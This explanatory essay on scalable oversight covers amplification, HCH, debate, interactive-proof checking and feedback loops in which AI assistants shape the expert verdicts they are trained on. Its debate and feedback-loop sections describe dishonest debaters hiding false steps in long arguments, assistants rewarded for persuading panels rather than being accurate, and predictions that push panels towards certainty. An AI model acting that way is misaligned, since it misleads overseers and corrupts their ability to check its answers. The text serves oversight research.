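Testing a simulated panel against existing verdicts, which are plentiful, can favour the wrong simulation if those verdicts are quick votes. In the earlier invented figures, deliberation would reverse the majority on 20% of the 6,000 answers. A simulation that reproduced every majority vote would therefore match only 80% of the deliberated verdicts. A second simulation that matched only 80% of the majority votes could match anywhere from 60% to 100% of the deliberated verdicts, reaching 100% if it departed from the vote on exactly the answers that deliberation would reverse. A developer who compared both simulations with the votes would choose the first, even if the second matched every deliberated verdict.

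The conference decisions in the peer-review study are a better standard than quick votes, since reviewers see the authors' replies before the conference decides. But the reviewers are still busy and working to a deadline. With another month, or with the results of later replication attempts, they might have accepted different papers. Models that had learned reviewers' usual preferences would therefore match the actual decisions well but might be poor at predicting better-informed ones.

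In Shao's replay of human discussions, the simulated groups agreed far too often. The peer-review groups also reached agreement all 600 times, though the researchers had instructed them to seek it. On 82 of the 100 papers, the models' private ratings afterwards repeated the agreed value. A developer can learn little from panels like these about which answers would leave physicians divided.

Sturgis could check the regression against results from a real deliberation, and a simulated panel needs the same kind of check. The most useful items for this are those on which the real panel overturned the vote. If the panel overturned 20% of votes, the hypothetical developer's 200 training verdicts would include about 40 such items.

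## Letting AI help the panel, and repeating the step

The invented specification allows the panel a literature database but no AI assistant. The experts spend ten of the 30 expert-hours in each deliberation reading, and an assistant could take over much of that work. If it did all the reading, the 12,000-hour budget would cover 600 deliberations instead of 400. But using an assistant changes the procedure, so the developer would have to record which verdicts the panel reached with one.

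Besides saving time, good assistants might help a panel answer questions that it couldn't answer alone. A model that learned to reproduce those answers would be a better assistant for the next panel. Iterated amplification repeats this step many times.

### One round of amplification and distillation

In the version that Christiano and colleagues published in 2018, one human expert works with several copies of a model. With a panel in the expert's place, a round goes like this:

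1. The panel splits a question into smaller ones. For the drug combination, it might ask whether the well-known trial included patients with kidney disease, whether anyone has since reported kidney damage from the two drugs together, and how much the combination lengthens life.
2. Copies of the assistant answer the smaller questions, one at a time if later questions depend on earlier answers.
3. The panel combines the answers into a verdict.
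4. The developer trains a model to give that verdict directly from the original question. This model becomes the next assistant.

The assistant starts by answering at random, so at first it learns only what people can answer without help. Once it can answer those questions, the panel can use it on slightly harder ones, and it learns those too. A later assistant might judge the drug combination in one go, and the panel could use that judgment to help evaluate a whole treatment plan.

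This works only if people with several copies of the model do better than one copy alone. The improvement can be small, since even a team that does 10% better gives the model something to learn. The way the panel combines the parts, rather than any outside test, defines a good answer. Combining them includes making value judgments, such as how much kidney damage to accept for a longer life. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* adds a safeguard in which the human and their assistants also inspect the model itself whenever its training target changes.

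To save the expert's time, Christiano and colleagues trained a second model to imitate how the expert splits questions and combines answers, and used it to generate the assistant's training examples. A developer could build a predictor of verdicts the same way. It would reproduce the panel's steps one by one, with the assistants' answers in between, instead of going straight from five votes to a verdict as the invented predictor does. It might therefore find the two later trials if the panels it learned from usually asked about newer evidence.

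The assistant also needs training on the narrow questions. The developer's 6,000 answers all involve the same broad question, whether the answer is sound, so the developer would have to collect questions about trial enrolment or drug doses separately.

### HCH, the limit of repetition

If the rounds went on forever and every model imitated its team perfectly, the result would be what Christiano named HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". *Humans consulting HCH* describes a person who can consult a machine that answers exactly as the person would if they had such a machine themselves. Each imagined copy of the person can consult further copies, without end.

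The alignment researcher Beth Barnes described how to build up to HCH on the podcast AXRP (2021). The first model imitates a person doing small tasks. The second imitates a person who hands small tasks to the first model, forming a tree two levels deep. Each further model adds a level. If everyone asks ten questions, the fourth model imitates 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 people, although no real person does more than split one question into ten and combine the answers.

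Christiano thought HCH was the best precise model available of a person's "enlightened judgment", though a problematic one. It gives the person more time and help but doesn't change their character. One of the copies will probably find the two later trials if the copies can search the literature, but every copy will still trust famous trials over obscure ones if the person habitually does.

When paulfchristiano (2018) posted a version on a forum under the same title, a reader objected that many different machines might fit the definition, some of them weird. For example, if the person passes every question on unchanged and repeats the reply, a machine that always answers "sound" fits the definition, and so does one that always answers "unsound". Starting with a person who consults nobody and adding one level at a time avoids this problem, because each level then has definite answers. But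 those answers may never stop changing as more levels are added, just as a panel with unlimited time may keep reversing itself.

### Two early experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested iterated amplification on five kinds of puzzle. In one, the model received a table that sends each of 64 items to another item, and had to work out where an item ends up after repeated passes through the table. To find the result of 20 passes, the method splits the question into two smaller ones: where the item is after ten passes, and where ten more take it from there.

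The model learned all five tasks, at worst modestly more slowly than a model trained on the correct answers, and used about twice as much computation per question. Learning how to split the questions took between 6,000 and 24,000 examples per task, while learning from correct answers took tens of millions. So the loop can work without correct answers to train on, at least when questions split cleanly. However, a hand-written program did the splitting, and the researchers acknowledged that the experiments gave no evidence on whether people can split interesting real-world questions.

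In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) used human feedback to train GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to summarize books. The model could take in only 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) at once, far too few for a novel, so a program cut each book into passages. The model summarized the passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary remained. Labellers wrote and compared summaries at the different levels without reading the whole book. Collecting examples from people who had read it would have cost over 50 times as much per example.

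For the final test, two labellers read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated summaries on a scale from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and just over 15% scored 5. On average, the model's summaries were much worse than those written by people, and they often read like lists of events.

Summaries of whole books scored well below the individual steps, because errors from lower levels built up. Labellers judged each summary only against the text directly beneath it, so a good summary of a faulty one could still earn a high rating. Given only a passage from *Pride and Prejudice* in which someone asks the main character for her hand in a dance, the model summarised it as a marriage proposal. Training higher up the tree was also difficult. A model trained on only the first branch of each tree did about as well as one trained on whole trees, and the last whole-tree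 model was noticeably worse than the one before it.

Current models can read a whole novel at once, so this task no longer needs a tree. But the weakness would also affect a medical panel. If the panel asks one assistant whether the first drug is safe for damaged kidneys and another whether the second is, both may correctly answer yes, and nobody learns that the drugs are harmful together.

### Forty steps, each right 98% of the time

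Suppose a verdict depends on 40 steps, each of which is right 98% of the time. If the mistakes are independent and any one of them spoils the verdict, the chance of getting through without an error is

0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 45%.

The panel could ask three assistants to attempt each step and take the majority answer. If their mistakes are independent, each step is then right with probability

0.98³ + 3 × 0.98² × 0.02 ≈ 0.9988,

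and all 40 are right about 95% of the time, for three times the work. If the three assistants always make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 45%. If half of each assistant's 2% error rate consists of mistakes that all three make together, it is about 66%.

Three copies of one model that search the same database will often miss the same trial, so 95% is probably too optimistic. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a 2026 paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, makes a related point, that debate and similar methods may fail because they have no good way to combine correlated evidence.

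The calculation is too pessimistic for verdicts that don't need every step to be right. A panel that finds two trials reporting harm may still answer "unsound" after misreading one of them. But the calculation also ignores the accuracy lost in training, which makes it too optimistic. In the 2018 puzzles, the model was always less accurate than the team it imitated. The team was also slightly less accurate on questions at one level than the model was on questions one level shallower.

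As a simple defence against mistakes, the program that split the puzzles returned a question mark when the smaller answers were inconsistent or inconclusive. A panel could likewise send back conflicting answers from its assistants. This would catch mistakes that make the assistants disagree, but not mistakes they all make.

### Debate, and arguments too long to check

Debate is another way to deal with an argument too large for people to check. In the form that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue about an answer and repeatedly narrow the dispute to one of the claims it depends on. A human judge decides only the last claim.

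Suppose one system says the answer about the drug combination is sound, and its opponent cites a later trial that reported kidney damage. The first system replies that patients in that trial took a higher dose, and the opponent points to the table of doses. A physician can settle this in minutes by reading the table, without having to find the trial.

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges on physics questions. They found remedies for several kinds of trickery. For example, to stop a debater from changing the meaning of an ambiguous statement, their rules let the opponent question a copy of the debater saved when it made the statement. The copy has no access to the rest of the debate, so it can't adjust its answers to fit.

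They found no remedy for what they call the *obfuscated-arguments problem*. A dishonest debater can give a long argument with a few false steps that neither debater can locate. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false but can't tell the judge which steps to check.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Mathematicians know it has prime factors, but nobody has found them. A dishonest debater claims it has none, because there are none below some number X and none above X. At least one of these statements is false, but anyone who could reliably tell which would be able to find the factors. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this argument would defeat debate. But for every physics question they studied, they could construct a dishonest argument that they couldn't distinguish from an honest one.

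A judge can have difficulty telling whether a long argument contains a mistake. If one step out of 40 is false, checking ten at random has only a 25% chance of finding it. If all 40 are correct, a dishonest opponent can still claim that each has a 2% chance of being wrong, which would mean a 55% chance of an error somewhere. In both cases the judge sees a few correct steps and a dispute over how likely a mistake is in the rest.

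Barnes and Christiano think that the problem may limit iterated amplification too, since a panel that combines 40 answers may be just as unable to find the bad one. They conclude that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for flaws or robust enough to hold despite a few. It may not be possible to write out the whole argument in simple steps. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that reasoning that is short in a form an AI system can judge may be far too long to write out in a form that people can judge.

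### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) respond by giving the opponent an easier task. A prover, Alice, splits her claim into smaller ones. Her opponent, an estimator called Bob, only has to give each one a probability, not find the false one. Alice then picks one of his probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If neither can locate a flaw, Bob wins.

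In the RSA-2048 example, Bob could give each of the two statements a probability of 50%. Alice doesn't know where the factors are either, so she can't say which probability is wrong. More generally, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice while using a comparable amount of computation.

The drawback is that an honest Alice is sure of winning only if her argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims have little effect on the conclusion. An argument that needs all 40 steps isn't stable, because Bob can lower the probability of each step from 100% to 98% and leave the conclusion at 45%. By contrast, an argument based on five studies that point to kidney damage is stable if any three would be enough to establish it. If each study has a 98% chance of being reliable, the chance that at least three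 are reliable is above 99.9% if their flaws are independent, and above 96% however their flaws are related.

Alice needs to find only one stable argument, but she may not be able to find one for some true claims, and the protocol then rejects them. That is safer than accepting false claims, but a chatbot trained on such verdicts would learn to avoid some correct answers. The theorem doesn't establish how often medical arguments are stable. A July 2026 version of the paper also corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which had defined stability in terms of the wrong kind of probability.

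### When human judges share a mistake

Debate also depends on the people who decide the final claims, and Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors. Geoffrey Irving proposes a partial defence in a 2025 post, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. He assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, although nobody knows which ones. Bob, the debater who argues against Alice's claim, may then replace the human answers on up to that fraction of questions with any answers he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only when she has an argument that holds no matter which questions, up to that fraction, people get wrong.

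Suppose the case for the drug combination depends on a single human judgment, that the well-known trial applies to patients like this one. Bob can win by replacing that judgment, even if it was correct. If several separate judgments each support the combination, he has to replace enough of them to defeat the case.

The weak point is that the error rate ε depends on which questions are asked. Physicians might be wrong on 2% of the questions they normally get, but trained debaters could steer towards strange questions, most of which are among the 2% they get wrong. As Irving notes, developers can record which questions the debates produce, but they still have to assume an error rate for those questions.

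The rule could also be too generous to Bob, as a commenter on the post suggested with an example from computing. In a medical version of that example, questions about one drug combination make up far less than 2% of medicine. If Bob can choose which answers to replace after he hears the topic, he can replace every relevant answer, which leaves an honest Alice little chance.

The commenter also asked how anyone could measure ε without knowing the true answers. One reply suggested having larger and more expert teams spend longer on some of the questions. The invented developer's deliberations do this, and in the earlier figures they reverse 20% of majority votes. Physicians should do better on a narrow question about a table of doses, but the developer would need evidence before assuming an error rate of 2%. This method also misses any mistake that the longer deliberation repeats. Another suggestion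 was to raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful work and then reduce it slightly. That bases ε on whether the system can still make progress, instead of on how often people are wrong.

### Testing debate as a source of labels

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested whether debate helps a weaker AI judge label a stronger model's answers. A proposer wrote a solution and argued for it, a critic agreed or disagreed, and the judge labelled the solution correct or incorrect. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the proposer argued alone. The tasks, all with known answers, were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning.

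The researchers scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. They also reviewed transcripts in which the judge reached the right label, to see how often it had worked through the problem itself.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change in score with debate (points) | Judge checked for itself: consultancy | Judge checked for itself: debate |
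|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairings that improved, judges approved wrong solutions 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often, and rejected correct ones about as often as before. This is useful for training, because approving a wrong solution rewards the model for producing it. The gain depends somewhat on how the judge's instructions are worded. For the larger Qwen pair, it fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points when the instructions were simpler.

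Elasky and colleagues attribute the split to whether the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and whether the judge checked the critic's claims. Both conditions held in the three successful pairings. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking once a critic was present. Because both conditions failed in the same two pairings, we can't tell from these results whether one matters more, and five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

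Further rounds of rebuttal didn't measurably change the labels, so a developer could use one critique per answer instead of a whole debate. But the researchers didn't train any model on the labels. A model trained against such a judge might learn to make mistakes that the critic misses.

The judges here were also AI models, and the problems had checkable answers, but a medical developer could still test a critic the same way. In the invented figures, the majority vote matches the deliberated verdict on 80% of answers. Before showing a critic to the panel, the developer could check whether the critic matches more than 80% of the 200 training verdicts. If it doesn't, its criticism is unlikely to improve the panel's judgment, and physicians might defer to it anyway.

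### How many checks a person needs

In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) consider a person who has to accept or reject a claim from a single AI system. The person makes a series of small checks, rejects the claim as soon as one fails, and accepts it after enough have passed.

The guarantee against false claims rests on two error rates. One is q, the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly. The other is 1 − c, the highest chance that the person makes a mistake in carrying out the check, where c is the lowest chance of doing it correctly. If every mistaken check happens to pass, which is the worst case, a false claim passes each check with probability at most

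1 − c(1 − q).

With n checks, the chance of accepting a false claim is at most this number to the power n. If the AI system always responds adequately, the chance of accepting a true claim is at least cⁿ.

If q is 50% and c is 98%, a false claim passes five checks at most 3.5% of the time, and a true claim passes them at least 90% of the time. With seven checks, these limits are 0.9% and 87%. Each extra check makes a false claim less likely to pass, but also gives the person another chance to reject a true one by mistake.

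A developer has to justify q. In Zhang and colleagues' example, an AI system claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement the schedule must meet and checks requirements at random. If there are 40 requirements and the schedule breaks one, a single random check misses the problem 97.5% of the time.

The same arithmetic applies to the 40-step argument with one false step. With c at 98%, it takes 121 random checks to bring the chance of accepting that argument below 5%, and with that many checks a correct argument is guaranteed only a 9% chance of acceptance. Checking every step once is better, because it accepts the false argument at most 2% of the time, but a correct argument is still guaranteed only a 45% chance of acceptance.

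Several small checks can be better than one large one if they are much easier to do correctly. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways for a person to check the product of two matrices (tables of numbers) with the same total effort. With five small random checks, the person accepts a false result at most 3.3% of the time, within the 5% target. Recalculating the whole product misses the target, at 6.2%, because the person is more likely to make a mistake. But these figures depend on the researchers' assumptions about how demanding each task is. If they halve the assumed demands of the full recalculation, it also meets the target.

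There is little evidence of how high c is for real people. The researchers used an AI model as the checker in their simulations. They also cite 2020 experiments by Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges flagged some invalid arguments, but their judgments of single steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

For the drug combination, q is even harder to justify, because no physician can list everything that must hold for a treatment to be sound. A conference organiser can list every requirement for a schedule before the AI system answers any questions. If the physicians' list omits the two drugs' combined effect on damaged kidneys, an unsound recommendation could pass every check on the list, however carefully the physicians work.

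## When the assistant shapes the verdict it is trained to predict

If a panel relies on an AI assistant and the developer trains the next assistant on the panel's verdicts, the first assistant's mistakes can also carry over to the next. Suppose the five physicians in the invented example ask an assistant about the drug combination. It reports that the well-known trial supports the combination but misses the two later trials, and the physicians, who haven't found them either, call the answer sound. The developer trains the next assistant on that verdict, so the next panel gets the same advice, and the assistants and panels continue to agree without anyone finding the later trials.

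In the notation for a deliberation, the assistant is part of H, the help the panel gets. If A₁ is the first assistant, A₂ the second and so on, the verdict in round t is

Yₜ = D(q, M, E, T, Aₜ, R; w),

and the developer trains Aₜ₊₁ to predict Yₜ. Aₜ agrees with this verdict to the extent that the panel followed its advice, and Aₜ₊₁ agrees with it to the extent that the training worked. The panel could follow bad advice, and the training could work perfectly, whether or not the drugs damage the patient's kidneys.

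Agreement between a panel and an assistant is good evidence that an answer is right only when they make their mistakes independently. If each is right on 80% of yes/no questions and their mistakes are independent, an answer they agree on is right with probability 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 94%. If the panel just repeats what the assistant tells it, they always agree, and the answer they agree on is right only 80% of the time.

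Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how much a model's suggestions can inflate its agreement with human labels. Crowdworkers labelled the themes in 200 excerpts from conversations about vaccines and health in New York, with five people per excerpt. The majority chose 40% of GPT-4's suggested labels when the workers couldn't see them, and 81% to 87% when they could, depending on how the screen displayed the suggestions. GPT-4's score for matching the human labels rose from 0.47 to 0.79 (out of 1), although its own labels were the same in both comparisons. The themes were open to interpretation, so the labels people chose after seeing suggestions may not have been worse. But a developer who saw only the 0.79 would think that the model predicted people's unaided judgments much better than it did.

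### Predictions that change the verdict

Machine-learning researchers call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that expects a borrower to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Another example in the paper is a biased coin whose chance of landing heads depends partly on the model's prediction.

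The coin example has a close medical equivalent. Suppose panels that haven't seen a prediction would reject the drug combination 70% of the time, and that showing them a prediction moves this rate by a fifth of the prediction's distance from 50%. A prediction of 70% then raises the rejection rate to 74%. A model retrained on those verdicts predicts 74%, which raises the rate to 74.8%, and repeated retraining brings both to 75%. A model that predicts 75% is *performatively stable*, meaning it is the best predictor of the verdicts it helps to produce, so retraining no longer changes it.

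Exaggerating would reduce the model's error further. A prediction of 83% would make panels reject the combination about 77% of the time. That prediction is too high, but the verdicts are less evenly split and therefore easier to predict, so the average squared error falls slightly, from 0.188 to 0.183. A developer who rewards an assistant for predicting verdicts and shows its predictions to the panel is also rewarding it for pushing the panel towards certainty.

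Standard tests may not reveal the problem. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that developers can always efficiently find predictions that match the outcomes those predictions influence, but that they can pass every test of calibration while explaining none of the variation in outcomes. Suppose an unsure panel adopts whatever probability the model shows it. A model that always predicts 50% would be perfectly calibrated but useless, while one that confidently predicted a verdict would be right every time. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which methods for finding a stable model lead to the one with the largest error, when each model is judged on the outcomes it produces.

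The bank's high interest rate can cause the predicted default. A prediction about the drug combination can change the panel's verdict, but not what the drugs do to kidneys. In other clinical uses, predictions do affect patients. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* that when clinicians change their decisions because of an imperfect model, they also change the outcomes in future data.

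Errors are harder to define when the question is about values. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) discusses the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator for small groups with opposing views on questions such as whether to lower the voting age. The machine drafts statements, predicts how each member would rank them, and shows the group the winner of this simulated election. Its developers trained it on people's rankings and ratings from the same procedure. Groups were less divided afterwards. They may have found common ground, or the machine's wording may have steered them, and no fact about the voting age could show which happened.

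### Shared errors, persuasion and harmless bootstrapping

A panel and an assistant can also agree on a wrong answer without influencing each other. Physicians and language models learn from much of the same literature, so both may base their answers on the well-known trial and miss the later ones. Hiding the assistant's answer from the panel prevents a self-fulfilling prediction but doesn't remove errors the two share.

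Persuasion is a separate risk that depends on what the training rewards. Suppose a developer rewards an assistant whenever the panel accepts its answer. The assistant is wrong on 20% of questions, and the panel accepts 95% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, which is 88% of all its answers. Halving the assistant's error rate would raise acceptance to 91.5%. Making its wrong answers more convincing, so that the panel accepts 90% of them, would raise acceptance to 94%. In this invented case, the reward favours persuasion over accuracy.

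Training on assisted verdicts can also help. If an assistant finds the two later trials and the physicians change their minds after reading them, the next assistant learns a better answer. Iterated amplification depends on improvements of this kind. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022), a study of models trained on data influenced by earlier models, finds that retraining can make a model more useful while also amplifying its biases. It also finds that retraining tends to be more stable when models reproduce the spread of answers in their data. For example, if 70% of panels reject an answer, a model preserves that split in the next dataset by predicting "unsound" 70% of the time, but removes the minority verdict if it always predicts "unsound".

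### A toy model of the loop

A simple calculation shows when the loop improves the assistant and when it makes it worse. Suppose every question has a yes or no answer, and the assistant is wrong on a share e of questions. The panel sees the assistant's answer, accepts a wrong one with probability a, and rejects a right one with probability r. If the next assistant copies the panel's verdicts perfectly, its error rate is

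a·e + r·(1 − e).

The first term counts the wrong answers that the panel accepted, and the second counts the right ones that it overturned. The error rate stops changing when this expression equals e, which happens at

e = r/(1 − a + r).

The table compares two invented panels, both of which start with an assistant that is wrong on 30% of questions.

| | Sceptical panel (a = 0.6, r = 0.05) | Deferential panel (a = 0.9, r = 0.02) |
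|---|---|---|
| Error after one round | 21.5% | 28.4% |
| Error after five rounds | 12% | 24% |
| Error once settled | 11% | 17% |
| Agreement with the assistant once settled | 91% | 97% |

The deferential panel agrees with its assistant more often than the sceptical panel does, but it is also wrong more often. The sceptical panel stops improving at an 11% error rate because it then corrects wrong answers as often as it makes right ones wrong, each on about 4.4% of questions.

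The loop can also make a good assistant worse. If the deferential panel started with an assistant that was wrong on 5% of questions, its error rate would gradually rise to 17%. Agreement would barely change, falling from 97.6% to 96.7%, so a developer who tracked only agreement would see little reason to worry.

Whether assistance is worthwhile also depends on how accurate the panel is without it. If both panels were wrong on 15% of questions when unaided, the sceptical panel would eventually make fewer errors with the assistant, and the deferential panel would make more.

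These results assume that each wrong answer has a fresh chance of being caught in every round, but a panel may accept the same wrong answers every time. Suppose it never rejects a right answer and misses 60% of wrong ones. If it misses a random 60% each round, repeated rounds eventually remove every error. But if it always misses the same ones, the error rate falls from 30% to 18% after one round and stays there, with 100% agreement from then on. The drug combination could be one of these cases, if no panel looks beyond the assistant's summary. A panel that sometimes rejects right answers would do even worse. If it rejected one on a question where it always accepts the wrong answer, no later round would correct the mistake.

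### How much people defer to an assistant

Two studies of assisted judgment give rough empirical values for a and r, though most participants were not experts. In the first study in *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people four two-choice questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants stated a probability for their answer, talked to a language model, and could then revise it. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's own answer was right on three of each person's four.

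People were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% afterwards, still below the model's 75%. When the model's own answer was wrong, people ended up with the right answer in 72 of 192 conversations. This overstates how well they caught its mistakes, because in 20 of those 72 the model had actually argued for the right answer.

The second study gave people more time and better sources. The researchers paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. All of them first saw an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time. Half also received a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. The list didn't help. Freelancers were right 73% of the time with it and 74% without it. Experts thought only about 40% of its suggestions were likely to be useful.

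Doing research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when the answer was wrong. They may have taken support for any part of GPT-4's argument as support for its conclusion. Ten other people who never saw GPT-4's answers were right 73% of the time, and the best two outscored all 106 participants. This group was small and not randomly assigned, but its results give no sign that seeing the answers made people more accurate.

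Shi and colleagues tested assistance on a larger scale, with 3,957 questions on topics such as deceptive AI behaviour and unsafe plans. Three online raters judged each question, and their most common answer was the group's verdict. One form of assistance showed the raters three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet, in random order and with reasons. The other used Google's Gemini to split a question into parts and suggest answers to many of them.

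Overall accuracy hardly changed, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with the candidate answers and 64.5% with the subtasks. But on questions that Sonnet got wrong, the groups' accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with the candidate answers. On questions that Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with the subtasks. On questions the models got right, accuracy rose by 7.3 percentage points with the candidate answers and 11.5 with the subtasks. Raters seldom found a better option among the candidates. On a test of detecting lies by AI systems, when the top candidate was wrong and another was right, only 11% of raters who chose a listed answer chose the right one.

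The results of both experiments can go into the toy model if a is the share of verdicts that are wrong when the AI is wrong, and r is the share that are wrong when the AI is right.

| Form of help | Model's error | Wrong verdicts when model is wrong (a) | Wrong verdicts when model is right (r) | Error once settled | People's error without help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation with a model | 25% | 63% | 18% | 32% | 45% |
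| Three candidate answers | 35% | 79% | 16% | 44% | 38% |
| Subtasks with suggested answers | 37% | 78% | 11% | 33% | 38% |

The loop with three candidate answers would end up worse than people working alone. The loop with subtasks would do better than both unaided people and the original model, because the raters overturned fewer right answers. The conversation loop would do better than unaided people but worse than the original model.

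These rough extrapolations assume that a and r stay the same as the assistant changes, and nobody in either study retrained a model on the verdicts. Shi and colleagues also warn that their comparisons between forms of help are observational, and the model answers they scored were not always the advice the raters saw. Physicians working in their own field might catch more mistakes.

### What makes an assistant persuasive

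*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how well AI systems can change people's minds when told to try. Across four experiments, 6,923 people had 18,978 text conversations. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after talking to an AI system or a human persuader.

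The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters. All had reached at least the semifinals of a big international contest, and four were world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win up to £1,000. The AI systems still moved opinion 4.6 points more than they did. The researchers then invited the debaters to practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. Afterwards, the 43 who returned still moved opinion 4.1 points less than the AI.

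The AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' message length and typing speed. The limits reduced its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of false claims (a correlation of 0.05).

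This is bad news for a panel that relies on noticing an assistant's mistakes. But the topics were matters of political opinion, and the listeners were members of the public. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, compared with 7.0 among those who knew less), so experts may be harder to sway. The researchers also instructed the systems to persuade, so the experiments don't show that training on panel verdicts would make an assistant persuasive.

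Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is only partly reassuring for a developer, because a verdict enters the training data on the day the panel gives it. The physicians might return to their earlier view within months, but the next assistant would already have learned the verdict they gave under the previous assistant's influence.

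### Defences and their gaps

Recording the panel's view before it sees any advice takes little extra work, and the invented developer already has five quick votes on every answer. Comparing these votes with the panel's later verdicts shows how often the panel moves towards the assistant's view, but not whether it was right to do so. People can still defer to the assistant after recording a view. Participants in the first study by Recchia and colleagues stated their initial probabilities, and still raised the probability they gave the model's answer from 53% to 81% on average. The first vote may also not be independent of the assistant if physicians use the same assistant at work or can guess its answer. Recchia and colleagues call this *implicit consultancy*.

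Panels that deliberate without an assistant provide a better comparison. Holding 50 of the 400 deliberations in the invented example this way, on randomly chosen answers, would take 1,500 expert-hours. If the assisted panels agreed with the assistant on 90% of answers and the unassisted panels on 75%, the assistant would probably be raising agreement by between 3 and 27 percentage points. The developer could therefore detect the assistant's influence but not measure it well. The comparison also doesn't show which panels are right. The unassisted verdicts might be worse on questions too hard for people to answer alone, which are the questions where assistance matters most.

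A developer could instead give the panel two assistants that argue for opposite answers. Half of the participants in the first study by Recchia and colleagues read arguments for both answers before their conversation. They did better on questions where the model was wrong, but no better overall, and their stated probabilities were less accurate. Two copies of one model may also both overlook the later trials. Limiting the length of their messages would reduce the effect of volume that Hackenburg and colleagues found, but it might also cut decisive evidence.

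Freezing the assistant breaks the loop, because verdicts no longer affect the advice that later panels receive. This prevents harm when the assistant is already good. In the toy model, if the frozen assistant errs on 5% of questions, the deferential panel's verdicts stay wrong on 6.4% instead of drifting up to 17%. If it errs on 30%, the verdicts stay wrong on 28.4%, and the developer gives up the improvement that the loop would have brought.

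The developer could also use an assistant from another company, but it may make many of the same mistakes. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between the errors of Sonnet and Gemini, compared with 0.41 between the errors of people and models. Schroeder and colleagues found that labels from GPT-4 and Meta's Llama matched each other better than either model's labels matched those of unassisted people.

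The most promising defence is to have the assistant supply evidence that the panel can check, without giving its own verdict. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which people relied on an AI system more appropriately when they saw search results and evidence but not its conclusion. For the drug combination, the assistant could list every trial of the two drugs in patients with kidney disease and leave the physicians to read them. This would still save the physicians much of the search time, and their verdict would depend on the trials rather than on the assistant's opinion of them.

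The physicians can check what is on the list but not what is missing from it, as with any evidence that someone else compiles. The developer could ask one physician on each panel to search without the assistant, then count how often that search finds an important trial missing from the list. This would catch some omissions, but not trials that both searches miss.

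## Auditing the predicted verdicts

An audit shows whether the predictor matches what the panels would conclude under the stated procedure, but not whether the panels are right about the medicine. The hypothetical developer can use the 200 answers in the audit sample for this check. The panels judging them should work without an AI assistant, because advice from a model similar to the predictor would inflate the agreement between the panels and the predictor.

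### Random draws and bets on the panel

The developer should finalize the predictor's estimate for every answer before drawing the answers to audit, so that nobody can tune the predictor to the drawn ones. Human forecasters can compete with the model on the same terms if the developer pays them for accuracy on the drawn answers. They have a reason to try hard on every answer, since a panel might deliberate on any of them. The number of deliberations doesn't have to grow with the number of predictions, because an audit of 200 answers is about as precise for 60,000 answers as for 6,000. A developer with more answers to label could therefore spend the extra money on longer deliberations.

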